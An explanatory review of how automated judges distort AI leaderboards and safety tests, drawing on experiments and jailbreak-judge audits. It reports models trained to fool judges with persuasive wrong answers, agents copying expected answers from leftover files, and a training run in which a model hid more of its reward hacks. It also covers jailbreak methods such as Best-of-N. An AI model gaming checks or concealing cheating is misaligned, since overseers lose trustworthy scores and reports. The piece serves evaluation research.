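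Developers can also overfit a leaderboard scored by people, by tuning a model to please voters in ways that have little to do with the quality of its answers. New votes don't correct for this. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick may be an example. As The Decoder reported, Meta entered an "experimental chat version", possibly tuned to give the detailed, neatly formatted replies that voters like. It ranked second, but dropped to fifth when the Arena adjusted for style. The version that Meta released ranked 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. The two versions were different models, so the gap between their ranks doesn't measure the effect of style alone. But the votes for the experimental version were real, and more votes of the same kind would have kept it near the top.

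Developers can learn from Arena data, but their access to it is unequal. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI and Google each received about a fifth of all the data, while 83 open-weight models together received about 30%. A developer that serves its own model to the Arena can record every prompt the model receives. These records help with future tests because some prompts recur. About 7% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again, word for word, in January 2025.

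To estimate how much Arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the Arena. They compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also evaluated each copy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
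|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled while the MMLU score fell slightly, which Singh and colleagues take as a sign of overfitting to the Arena. But the experiment used OpenAI's GPT-4o as the judge instead of human voters, so LMArena says the result doesn't support claims about the Arena itself. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate 98.6% with the Arena's, but that figure may not hold for models trained on Arena data. MMLU is also a weak check on general quality, since a model can become much better at writing answers without knowing more facts. The experiment does show that a modest amount of data from the right source can greatly raise the score an automated judge gives a model, but we don't know how much of the improvement people would have noticed.

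### What carries over to safety tests

It would be tempting to conclude from Kaggle that safety leaderboards are mostly sound. The conclusion is reasonable for one kind of error. If a safety test has thousands of varied items, keeps them secret and limits submissions, developers probably won't overfit the items by much. But Kaggle's public and private parts share a scorer, which usually just compares each answer with a recorded one. The human-judged rate and the scorer error are therefore the same, on average, in both parts, and they cancel out:

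public score − private score = public sampling error − private sampling error

If a model learned to open every answer with an apology, the automated judge might flag 8% of its answers instead of 20%, even though people would find them just as harmful as before. The public and private scores would both improve by 12 percentage points, so a Kaggle-style audit that compares the two would not reveal the problem.

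Many safety tests are too small for the Kaggle result to be reassuring, even about ordinary overfitting. FAR.AI's full test has 72 requests per domain, and Gray Swan's cheating score covers 25 scenarios. If 20 equally good attacks each had a long-run success rate of 75%, the best would score about 84% on 72 requests, compared with 76% on 10,000. Testers can turn a few dozen requests into thousands of prompts by wrapping each one in many jailbreaks, but this helps less than adding thousands of separate requests would. The prompts still come from a few dozen requests, much as the 4,000 recordings in one Kaggle contest came from seven people.

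The proposed reasons why Kaggle entrants overfit so little also look weaker for safety leaderboards. Safety verdicts usually have only two values, so each score reveals more about individual items than it would with many categories. An automated attack can use every past score, while an analyst mostly remembers recent ones. A developer who tunes to a safety leaderboard may also never face a private score that counts. Models may still be similar enough to limit overfitting, but that would not help if their shared habits fooled the judge.

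A Kaggle entrant also has to submit answers to get a score, which limits the number of attempts and leaves a record. Many safety judges, however, are models that anyone can run. Craswell and colleagues consider this kind of access the most harmful for a search benchmark, because researchers can test as often as they like with no public record. When a safety benchmark's prompts and judge are both public, nobody outside the developer knows how many versions the developer tried, so formulas that depend on the number of submissions are of little use. Keeping the prompts secret solves only part of the problem. A developer who knows which judge the leaderboard uses can write similar prompts, run the judge on its own model's answers and train against the verdicts without seeing a test item.

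## Experiments that train systems against an automated judge

Several researchers have trained models against an automated judge to see whether a better score comes with better answers. They mostly use school mathematics, where a program can compare every final answer with a known solution. The known solution serves the same purpose as a human label on a safety test.

### Hiding the correct answer

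The experimenter rewards a model for writing answers that an automated judge accepts. The judge sees the problem and the model's answer but not the correct answer. A separate program checks the model's answers to new problems, and its results are not used in training. If the judge accepts more answers while accuracy stays flat or falls, the gain in score came from the judge's mistakes. Overfitting to the training problems can't explain the gain, because the checked problems are new.

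The experimenter can also repeat the training with a reward for correct answers instead, keeping everything else the same. Comparing the two runs shows what the judge's reward caused, which is rarely possible to determine from the records of real leaderboards. However, none of the experiments below measures how often a public safety ranking puts systems in the wrong order, and most use models far smaller than those in such rankings.

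In 2023, Gao, Schulman and Hilton optimised language models against reward models, which are programs trained to predict how good an answer is. The predicted score kept rising while true quality first improved and then fell, and larger reward models were harder to exploit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, treats a rising score with falling quality as the sign of overoptimisation, but notes that a model can also exploit a scorer from the start, without quality improving first. The newer experiments mostly fit this second pattern.

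### Higher acceptance without higher accuracy

Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school word problems from a collection called GSM8K. Eight other open-weight models served as judges, in 12 pairings of judge and model. Training changed the model but never the judge. Each step of the method, a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, went as follows:

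1. The model writes eight solutions to each of eight problems.
2. The judge reads each solution and answers whether its final answer is correct. The reward depends on how strongly the judge favours "Yes" over "No".
3. The training makes solutions that beat the average for their problem more likely, and the others less likely.

Every five or ten steps, the model also answered 200 held-out problems. The table gives the results after 150 steps for the three Qwen2.5 judges.

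| Judge | Model | Answers the judge accepted | Answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 0.5B | 68% → 100% | 33% → 9% |
| 3B | 0.5B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 7B | 0.5B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | 1.5B | 78% → 99% | 61% → 43% |
| 3B | 1.5B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 7B | 1.5B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |

Acceptance rose in all 11 pairings for which Wang recorded it, but average accuracy never rose by more than four percentage points in any of the 12 pairings, even at its peak. The wrong solutions that the judges accepted were mostly fluent, with an ordinary slip. In one that the 7B judge accepted, the model correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added them up to 31 instead of 41.

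These results include clear rank reversals, with correct answers standing in for human labels. The 1.5B judge accepted every answer from the trained 0.5B model, which got 9% right, but only 78% of the answers from the untrained 1.5B model, which got 61% right. A leaderboard that used this judge would rank the less accurate model first. The acceptance rates are only roughly comparable, because Wang set the acceptance threshold separately for each pairing, but the models' accuracy differs by 52 percentage points.

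In the control runs, Wang rewarded correct answers instead. The 1.5B model gained 5.4 points on 500 held-out problems, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 9.6, so its failure to improve under the judges was due to their rewards. The 0.5B model gained only 2.2 points, which could be noise, so flat accuracy in that model is weak evidence about the judge. The fall to 9% is stronger evidence, since the same model finished at 32% in its control run. The fall to 25% under the 3B judge is less conclusive.

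A developer watching the training might have missed all this, because the accuracy of the answers produced during training rose in 11 of the 12 pairings. For the 0.5B model under the 3B judge, it rose from 24% to a peak of 39%. The models chose their words with some randomness during training but answered the held-out problems without it. Wang examined four pairings after 50 steps and found that the training had mostly made the random answers more like the ones each model already gave without randomness.

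Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, found a larger gap when one model both wrote the answers and judged them. Zhou calls the separate check a hidden anchor. In each of two rounds, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 problems, judged them, and then trained to prefer the accepted ones. The audit compared the judge's verdicts with the hidden answers on 1,319 test problems:

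| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Answers the judge accepted | 72% | 94% |
| Answers that were correct | 21% | 20% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65% | 91% |

Before training, the judge's acceptance rate was 31 points higher for correct answers than for wrong ones. After training, the difference was 6 points, so the judge's verdicts barely indicated whether an answer was correct.

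The wrong answers had become more persuasive. The model both wrote and judged the answers, but the increase in acceptance was not just a result of it becoming a more lenient judge. On a smaller set of problems, the original, untrained judge accepted 89% of the new wrong answers, compared with 65% of the earlier ones. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, acceptance barely changed relative to accuracy, and accuracy rose by about three points.

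With a 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model in both roles, only three of five runs showed a significant rise in acceptance without a rise in accuracy.

### How much room there is to exploit a judge

Zhou's 74-point gap between acceptance and accuracy comes from a deliberately difficult setting. The model had to answer without reasoning at length, which kept its accuracy near 20% and left many wrong answers for the judge to accept. The gap follows from the judge's two error rates:

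acceptance − accuracy = (1 − accuracy) × (share of wrong answers accepted) − accuracy × (share of correct answers rejected)

The gap can never exceed 1 − accuracy. When the model could reason before answering, it started at 84% accuracy, so the gap could be at most about 16 points. Zhou observed a gap of 9 points after training.

The same arithmetic suggests that attackers have more to gain from a safety judge's mistakes than defenders do. Suppose people would call 10% of a model's answers harmful. A developer who trains the model to satisfy the judge can hide at most those 10 percentage points, unless the training also makes the model more harmful. An attacker could gain up to 90 points, because the judge might wrongly flag any of the harmless answers. Attack scores could therefore be badly inflated even when model scores are off by only a few points, though a few points may still be enough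 to change the order of the leading models.

### Whether a better judge solves the problem

Better judges were harder to exploit in Wang's experiment. Wang measured a judge's quality before training by its AUC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen correct answer a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. The depth of exploitation was

(share of wrong answers accepted late in training − share at the start) / (1 − share at the start)

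For the 0.5B model and the 3B judge, the share rose from 27% to 86%, which closed about 81% of the gap to 100%. Under the 7B judge, training closed 37% of the gap. Across the 12 pairings, judge quality and depth of exploitation had a rank correlation of −0.69, where −1 would mean that a better judge always allowed less exploitation.

The 95% interval for that correlation runs from −0.94 to −0.14, and it is probably too narrow, because the calculation treats pairings that share a judge or a model as independent. A judge's size alone also predicted the depth poorly across model families. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the depth was 37% for Qwen, 67% for Llama and 85% for OLMo. Even the best judge was accepting about half of all wrong answers by the end.

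Wang also tested whether the judge's lead over the model matters more than the judge's own quality. The 3B judge had a bigger lead over the 0.5B model than the 7B judge had over the 1.5B model, yet training exploited the 3B judge sooner, capturing 30% of the available room after about 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge. This is evidence against the importance of the lead, but Wang concludes that 12 pairings are too few to tell whether the lead or the judge's quality matters more.

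Other features of the experiment limit how far its results generalise. It used one kind of task, one judge prompt and one training recipe, with only two to four runs per pairing. The judges gave a yes-or-no verdict without reasoning first, and none had been trained specifically for judging. The training also had no penalty for drifting away from the original model, which is a common restraint. Wang cites work by Huang and others in which models still exploited more accurate verifiers, especially fine-tuned ones. Safety testing often relies on fine-tuned judges, which may be exploitable too.

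Adding more judges gave only limited protection. Zhou gave the 4B model's wrong answers to judges from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and counted an answer as accepted only if all three accepted it. This panel accepted 44% of the wrong answers before the self-play and 65% afterwards, averaged over three runs. Training directly against such a panel raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. It also raised the share accepted by a larger Qwen judge not used in the training, from 56% to 85%.

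Zhou's explanation is that all the judges respond to how plausible an answer looks, so a more plausible wrong answer fools all of them. Wang's results support only part of this. Wrong answers that exploited the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly fooled a Llama judge, but those that exploited the 1.5B judge hardly did. A very weak judge may have faults that stronger judges don't share.

Zhou got the judge to reject almost all wrong answers by making it write down its own answer before grading the proposed one. The judge still accepted 72% of wrong answers when the prompt only told it to recompute the answer and reject when uncertain. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write its own answer first, even though it could see the proposed solution throughout. The judge could solve 93% of the problems by itself but tended to follow a solution it was shown. When Zhou trained a system with rewards from a judge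 that never saw the proposed solution, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. This prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed roughly flat.

The method requires a judge that can do the task. On programming problems, it made a 1.7B judge slightly worse because most of the judge's own solutions were wrong. The method also requires answers that a program can match exactly, and there is no single correct text to compare a possibly harmful answer with. The nearest equivalent in safety testing may be a list, written in advance, of what a harmful answer would have to contain. FAR.AI's evaluators already use such a list alongside their other criteria. Zhou leaves open-ended tasks like this to future work, so we don't know whether a list would remain reliable if a model were trained to beat it.

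### Exploiting a judge without training the model

Selecting outputs with an automated judge can make a model's score misleading even if the model's weights don't change. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 programming problems and used the judge to choose among them. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 percentage points above the share that passed hidden tests. With the program the judge chose from each set of 16, the gap was 59 points, while the share that passed the tests rose only from 27% to 29%. Attacks that search for outputs a safety judge will flag work in much the same way.

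Developers also improve systems by rewriting their instructions, often with another model, the optimiser, that proposes changes and keeps those that raise the judge's score. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes several months of running this process on contract review and code assessment. In one case, the judge gave higher scores to an agent's explanations when they contained certain keywords. The optimiser rewrote the instructions so that every explanation opened with a standard passage full of these keywords. The pass rate for explanations rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent became no more precise at finding defects.

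This is scorer overfitting, so testing on new contracts would not reveal it. The size of the jump is less certain because the two rates probably cover different sets of explanations. None of the test suites Wahi lists has a number of cases that could produce both percentages.

Wahi's most dramatic score had a different cause. Agents passed all 47 cases in a contract-analysis test, but only 68.1% when Wahi ran them in a clean environment. In the original runs, the agents could open files left over from earlier evaluations, and they copied the expected answers that some of those files contained. The judge scored the copied text correctly, because it matched what the test asked for. New contracts without stored answers would have exposed the copying, so it is closer to overfitting the test items than to overfitting the scorer. The clean environment also removed the agents' tools, which could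 account for part of the 32-point difference.

A badly written test case revealed that the agents were copying expected answers. Its expected answer listed a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal compliance violation, which no honest analysis would report. Wahi now includes one impossible case in each test suite, so that a perfect score triggers an investigation. This catches copying, but it would not have caught the agent that learned which words raised the judge's scores.

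Tuning the judge can go wrong too. Wahi tried to bring a judge's 1-to-5 ratings of code quality closer to reference ratings. One proposed change replaced the scoring rubric with a placeholder. The judge stopped producing usable ratings, and the testing software silently recorded a 3 every time. Because 3 was close to the average reference rating, the mean error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the software chose the broken prompt. A safety tester who selects a judge by overall agreement runs a similar risk. If people call 90% of a set of outputs harmless, a judge that calls everything harmless agrees with them 90% of the time.

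### Judges that are also parts of the system

Some developers build a judge into the product, where it filters bad answers or chooses the best of several. Dietz, writing about search systems in *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component*, accepts that the resulting improvements hold up when people assess them. But building in a judge causes problems for a leaderboard that uses the same judge or one much like it.

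In the process Dietz describes, researchers first check the judge properly by comparing it with human assessors on existing systems, and they find good agreement. Developers then discover that they can use the judge's verdicts to improve their systems, and many do. The earlier check no longer applies, because it covered systems built without the judge's help. Leaderboard rankings increasingly depend on how closely systems are fitted to the judge, and the seemingly good scores encourage more developers to use its verdicts.

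Safety testing can have this problem because a classifier such as Llama Guard can both filter a model's answers and score them. Suppose two models would each give harmful answers to 10% of prompts without a filter. The leaderboard's judge catches 90% of harmful answers and wrongly flags 2% of harmless ones. Developer A uses this same judge as a filter and replaces every flagged answer with a refusal. Developer B uses a different filter, which catches 95% of harmful answers.

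| | Developer A | Developer B |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful by human label, before filtering | 10% | 10% |
| Harmful by human label, after filtering | 1% | 0.5% |
| Flagged by the leaderboard's judge | 0% | about 2% |

Both filters make their models much safer, but the leaderboard ranks A first although people would prefer B. A scores zero because its filter has already removed everything the judge can detect.

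Dietz doubts that panels of judges, varied prompts or judges from different model families can solve this, because developers can build any of them into their systems. Zhou's training run against a three-judge panel is good evidence for that view. Dietz considers human judgment the exception, but this seems right only for new judgments. Developers can train on old human labels, and they can tune a model to please human voters, as Meta may have done with Maverick. Dietz proposes collecting new human judgments on the current submissions in every cycle, which avoids most of this difficulty.

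### Training that made cheating harder to see

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run that was not part of any production model. Google analysed it to estimate what happens when training acts directly on the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Over the course of training, terms related to reward hacking, a form of cheating, became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

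If the number of hacks also grew by 26%, the number of hacks the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. This is only an estimate, because solution features are an indirect sign of hacking. The evidence that training caused this silence comes from a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, so training could not act on it directly. In that run, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before. A tester who ranked the model's early and late versions by how rarely they mentioned cheating would have put the late version first, although its solutions showed more signs of cheating.

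## Audits that check safety judges' verdicts against human labels

A request for help with a cyberattack has no answer key, unlike the problems in the mathematics experiments. Auditors of safety judges therefore have people label the outputs, then compare those labels with the judge's verdicts.

Auditors mostly report the judge's accuracy, which is the share of outputs on which it agrees with people, along with its precision and recall (the true positive rate). Precision matters most for attack success rates, because each reported success is an output the judge flagged, and people may not consider it harmful.

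Precision also depends on how common harmful outputs are. A judge that flags 90% of harmful outputs and 5% of harmless ones has a precision of 95% when half the outputs are harmful, 67% when 10% are, and 15% when 1% are. Precision measured on one set of outputs therefore may not hold for another.

### An audit of 6,642 attack outputs

*A Coin Flip for Safety*, by Leo Schwinn and colleagues, is the largest fully human-labelled audit of this kind. They drew 100 harmful requests at random from HarmBench's 400 and tested them on four open-weight models: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 32B, Gemma 3 1B and Gemma 3 27B. They compared five attacks, one of which was sending the plain request repeatedly.

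People rated each output from 1 (outright refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and a rating of 3 or more counted as harmful. The rating depended on whether the model tried to comply, so instructions that would never work could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 outputs themselves, and paid labellers who had passed a ten-question quiz labelled the other 4,272. The researchers reviewed 90 of the paid assignments and agreed with 95% of the verdicts on whether an output was harmful.

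They then tested four specialised judges: Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and HarmBench's own classifier. For the main test, they selected 2,746 outputs, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each combination of attack and model. A judge that guesses, or that always gives the same verdict, is right 50% of the time on this set.

The judges did little better than that, with three of them reaching overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%. Accuracy also depended on which model had written the outputs. On answers to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right 45% of the time for Llama and 58% for the larger Gemma. Changing the threshold for a harmful verdict would not have helped much. JailJudge's AUC on Llama's outputs, where 0.5 is guessing, ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 depending on the attack. The lowest figure was for GCG-REINFORCE, which uses a judge's verdicts to guide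 its search, and the highest was for a closely related attack that doesn't. This difference would be expected if the search had found outputs that judges get wrong, although a single comparison is weak evidence.

Some requests were much easier to judge than others. Schwinn and colleagues raised the judges' average accuracy from 57% to 70% by keeping only the 41 requests on which the judges did best. They propose these requests as a more reliable benchmark. Some of the gain is probably luck, because they used the same labels to choose the requests and to measure the improvement. A ranking based on easily judged requests could also leave out subtler kinds of harm.

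Combining the judges did not solve the problem. The average of their scores had no clear relationship with the human ratings, and on several requests the judges were almost unanimous but consistently wrong. Three of the four judges had accuracies of 51% to 59%, but each was right only 17% to 30% of the time on outputs that the other three had misjudged. If the judges' mistakes were independent, their accuracy would not have dropped on those outputs. A majority vote can't correct mistakes that most of the panel shares, as Zhou also found in mathematics. Some of these cases may be errors in the human labels, since a wrong label makes every judge that got the output right look wrong.

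### How repeated tries produce false successes

Testers usually count an attack as successful on a request if the judge flags any of the outputs it produced. That is how the attack on a harmless model, described earlier, could score 87%. If the judge wrongly flags a share f of harmless outputs and its mistakes are independent, then for such a model

chance of at least one false success in N tries = 1 − (1 − f)^N

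A better judge only delays the problem:

| Tries per request | 1% of harmless outputs flagged | 0.1% flagged | 0.01% flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 10% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 63% |

The Best-of-N attack can make 10,000 tries. To keep the chance of a false success below 5% over all of them, a judge could wrongly flag at most about one harmless output in 195,000. A few thousand labels are too few to verify a rate that low.

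Real mistakes are unlikely to be independent, so they inflate the success rate less over repeated tries. Suppose the judge still flags 1% of harmless outputs overall, but all of its mistakes come from a tenth of the requests, where it flags 10% of harmless outputs. After 100 tries per request, the false success rate is about 10% instead of 63%, because the other requests never produce a mistake.

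In the comparison that Schwinn and colleagues highlight, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after they multiplied each rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In a hypothetical example of how such a reversal can happen, the judge catches 90% of harmful outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones for each of two attacks.

| | Attack with 100 tries | Attack with one try |
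|---|---|---|
| Harmful outputs per try, by human label | 0.1% | 30% |
| Requests scored as successes | 66.5% | 27.7% |
| Judge precision | 8% | 97% |
| Success rate multiplied by precision | 5.5% | 27% |
| Requests with at least one harmful output | 9.5% | 30% |

The judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on both attacks, but on one of them it has a hundred chances per request to make them. The automated ranking therefore puts the weaker attack first by a wide margin.

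The last two rows differ because multiplying by precision accounts for only one flagged output per request. If the attacker stops at the first flagged output, 5.5% of requests yield real harm. An attacker who could read all 100 outputs would find a harmful one for 9.5% of requests. Best-of-N therefore ranks last if the tester accepts one flagged output as proof of success, but it might have ranked higher if the tester had read all its outputs. Schwinn and colleagues recommend collecting several flagged outputs per request, and they found that Best-of-N needed considerably more of them than other attacks to be confident that at least one was harmful.

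They also found that human ratings of harmfulness stayed roughly flat as attacks went through more rounds of optimisation. People rated only outputs that a judge had flagged, so this result describes how harmful the flagged outputs were at each stage. The extra rounds could still have increased the number of harmful outputs.

### What the coin-flip result measures

People labelled only outputs that a fifth judge, a fine-tuned version of StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. The researchers chose this design because most attack attempts end in a refusal, and labelling thousands of refusals would have used up their budget. As a result, every harmless output in the accuracy test was one that StrongREJECT had wrongly flagged, which made the test unusually hard for the other four judges. The design also meant that nobody looked for harmful outputs that StrongREJECT had missed.

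A judge can be close to guessing on such a set and still be accurate on ordinary outputs. If 90% of outputs are easy and a judge labels 99% of those correctly, its overall accuracy will be about 95% even if it labels only 55% of the rest correctly. That overall accuracy would give little assurance about a ranking of attacks, because the reported successes are the outputs the judge flags, and those include many of the hard cases.

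The preprint of *A Coin Flip for Safety* also gives inconsistent figures for harmful outputs. It lists 1,437 outputs as harmful (78%) and 5,205 as harmless (22%), but 1,437 is 22% of the 6,642 total. The counts are probably right and the percentages swapped, because the preprint also reports that the number of outputs falls at each step from rating 1 to rating 5. Ratings 1 and 2, the harmless ones, would then cover at least two fifths of the outputs, well above 22%. The abstract at ICML, a machine-learning conference, repeats the total of 6,642 labels but doesn't say how many were harmful.

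The difference matters because StrongREJECT had flagged every labelled output, so its precision on them was about 22% if the counts are right and 78% if the percentages are right.

HarmBench's classifier did much better in several other audits. In *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, Gao (2026) tested it on 596 outputs, each labelled by three people, that HarmBench's developers had collected to validate it. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026), a study of defences, sampled 25 outputs labelled as jailbroken and 25 labelled as not jailbroken from each experiment. *JailbreakBench* (2024) used 200 jailbreak prompts and responses, labelled by three experts, and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones.

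| Audit | Outputs | Result for HarmBench's classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Gao | The classifier's own validation set | 90% accuracy |
| *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* | Equal numbers labelled jailbroken and not | 82% and 90% accuracy in two settings |
| *JailbreakBench* | Jailbreak responses and harmless lookalikes | 26.8% of harmless outputs flagged |
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Outputs another judge had flagged, half of them harmful | 45% and 58% accuracy on plain requests to two models |

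The filter most likely explains these differences, since it removed the easy refusals from the harmless half. The balance between harmful and harmless outputs can't explain them, because the *CASCADE* samples were balanced too. A tester who reads that a judge is 90% accurate therefore needs to know which outputs it was tested on.

### Inflated scores and the order of attacks

The filter did not affect *How Real is Your Jailbreak?* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), which evaluated five attacks on four models with 200 requests for each combination. Five graduate students assessed the results and settled disagreements by majority vote. An attack counted as successful only if the answer was relevant, detailed and correct.

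Liu and colleagues report that a widely used GPT-4 scorer overestimated attack success by an average of 27 percentage points. Averaged over the 20 combinations of attack and model, people labeled 11.1% of cases successful and GPT-4 labeled 38.6% successful, about three and a half times as many.

An overestimate this large does not always change the ranking. The table shows averages across the four models for the attack that people ranked last.

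| Scorer | Average success rate, all attacks | Success rate of the attack people ranked last | Its place among the five |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 11.1% | 5.8% | 5th |
| StrongREJECT | 21.1% | 6.8% | 5th |
| HarmBench's classifier | 35.9% | 29.8% | 3rd |
| GPT-4 | 38.6% | 37.6% | 2nd |
| Llama Guard | 39.4% | 25.8% | 5th |
| Keyword rule | 70.0% | 90.9% | 1st |

Llama Guard and StrongREJECT both ranked all five attacks in the same order as people did, although Llama Guard inflated the scores slightly more than GPT-4. GPT-4 moved the weakest attack up to second place, and the keyword rule put it first. That attack hides requests inside coding tasks, which weaker models often failed to follow. Their answers usually weren't refusals but had little to do with the original request, so a scorer that mainly checked for refusals counted them as successes.

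The ranking of the models changed much less than the ranking of the attacks. Human labelers found the fewest successful attacks against Llama 2, followed by GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini and Vicuna, and even the keyword rule gave this order. GPT-4 and HarmBench's classifier swapped only the last two, whose success rates were nearly equal under human labels (13.7% and 14.0%). The scorers' mistakes seem to have depended more on the attack than on the model. Because every model faced the same five attacks, much of the error affected all the models' averages similarly. With only four models, some of this agreement could be chance, but it suggests that rankings of attacks are more likely to change under human judgment than rankings of models tested with the same attacks.

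The inflation is partly due to the rarity of real successes. In Gao's audit, 45% of outputs were harmful, and HarmBench's classifier caught 97% of them while wrongly flagging about 16% of the harmless ones. If only 11.1% of outputs were harmful, the same error rates would give a success rate of about 25%, and only 43% of the flagged outputs would be harmful. The classifier's actual figure in the audit by Liu and colleagues was a 35.9% success rate. The remaining gap probably comes from attack outputs that are harder to judge and from the students' stricter standard.

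A more detailed rubric can reduce inflated attack scores. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that their scoring systems lacked criteria specific to each request. For each of 200 harmful questions, it lists the content that a useful answer would contain, with an average of 4.3 items per question. An answer's score is the share of those items that a language model finds in it. Across five models, the most successful of ten attacks averaged about 30%, although success rates above 90% had been reported for some of the attacks on earlier benchmarks.

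Huang and colleagues also compared the rankings from different scorers. A keyword rule for detecting refusals ranked the attacks that need no access to a model's weights in almost the reverse of the new scorer's order. Three other scorers based on language models broadly agreed with the new one. Because all of these scorers are automated, the comparison can't show how people would rank the attacks, but it does make the keyword rule's ranking hard to defend.

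In the same study, HarmBench's classifier flagged 64% of the failed answers that merely reworded the request, but 13% of those that gave only general advice. This difference may help explain why judges treat attacks differently, since an attack that often produces reworded requests would get a higher score than an equally unsuccessful attack that produces general advice. The rates are approximate because a model, rather than people, sorted the failures into types, and because a few of the answers did contain some harmful information.

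Two experts checked 700 items from the study by hand. DeepSeek-V3, the model that produced the reported scores, agreed with one expert 97% of the time and the other 95%, while the experts agreed with each other 93% of the time. Huang and colleagues sampled the items from 32,491 examples, which is roughly the number of answers times the number of points per list, so each item seems to be a single point on a list rather than a whole answer. If so, the high agreement is less impressive, because only about 12% of the points were present on average and a scorer that always replied "absent" would have agreed with people about 88% of the time. GPT-4o did about as well as that, agreeing with one of the experts 88.5% of the time.

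### Harm that judges miss

Gao found that judges can also make attacks look far less successful than they are. Besides HarmBench's classifier, he tested three small general-purpose models, which were limited to one-word verdicts on whether an output was harmful. The last column below is calculated from the precision and recall he reports.

| Scorer | Precision | Recall | Share of the 596 outputs flagged |
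|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench's classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 3% |

Someone choosing a judge by precision alone would pick Qwen2.5-7B, which missed more than four fifths of the harmful outputs. Multiplying a judge's figure by its precision lowers the HarmBench classifier's from 53% to 44%, close to the human figure. For Qwen2.5-7B, it lowers a figure that is already far too low, so a proper correction also has to account for missed harm.

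The models were small and Gao did not tune the judges' instructions, so these results are weak evidence of how well a prompted judge could perform. HarmBench's classifier also had an advantage, because its developers had built the collection of outputs to validate that classifier.

Gao then added innocuous framing to harmful outputs that each judge had correctly flagged, leaving the harmful content unchanged. The three prompted judges changed their verdicts to harmless in 57% to 100% of cases. An opening refusal alone changed 39% to 88% of their verdicts. HarmBench's classifier changed its verdict in only 3.4% of cases, but an automated search using the classifier's weights reversed its verdict on 21 of 30 outputs. Two annotators checked 80 of the changed verdicts and, after discussing their disagreements, found that all 80 outputs were still harmful. In two cases, the opening refusal had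 also misled one of the annotators.

The most striking figure for this kind of bias is the 98% effect of an apology, which comes from an artificial test. *Safer or Luckier?* (Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, 2025) collected 2,303 pairs of answers, had three people label each pair, and tested 11 judges. In one test, the judge saw an answer beside a copy that began with an apology and had to say which was safer. The right verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo almost always chose the copy with the apology.

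A second test was closer to how testers compare models. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant took pairs of answers from two different models and added an apology to all the answers from one of them. The largest change in that model's win rate was 15 percentage points, with GPT-4 Turbo as judge. The win rate changed by one point with Command R Plus and fell by eight points with Command R. A shift of 15 points could turn a 45% win rate into 60% and reverse a ranking of two models, but it would not overturn a large lead.

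Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant found that the judges that agreed most with people were not necessarily the least affected by irrelevant wording, and that larger models were not consistently more resistant. Carefully chosen panels were more robust than single judges but were still affected. This result favours panels more than the one in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, where the judges shared many more of their mistakes.

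The bias toward apologies affects which of two answers a judge rates as safer. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) directly measured how often judges missed harmful outputs, and found that changes with no effect on an output's safety could add up to 24 percentage points to a judge's miss rate. The design used by Schwinn and colleagues could not detect such errors, because harmful outputs that StrongREJECT missed would never have reached a labeller.

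Missed harm can also change how attacks rank. In *Who Judges the Judges?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested seven specialised judges on Chinese questions and answers. They disguised 538 risky queries in 21 ways and collected 37,660 answers from four large open models, including 35,508 replies to disguised queries.

Their reference labels are only partly human. Three strong language models first labelled each answer, and a fourth reviewed any disagreement. Three experts then checked 20% of the answers on which the first three models agreed, 40% of those with a two-to-one split, and 80% of those on which all three differed. The results therefore partly measure agreement with stronger models.

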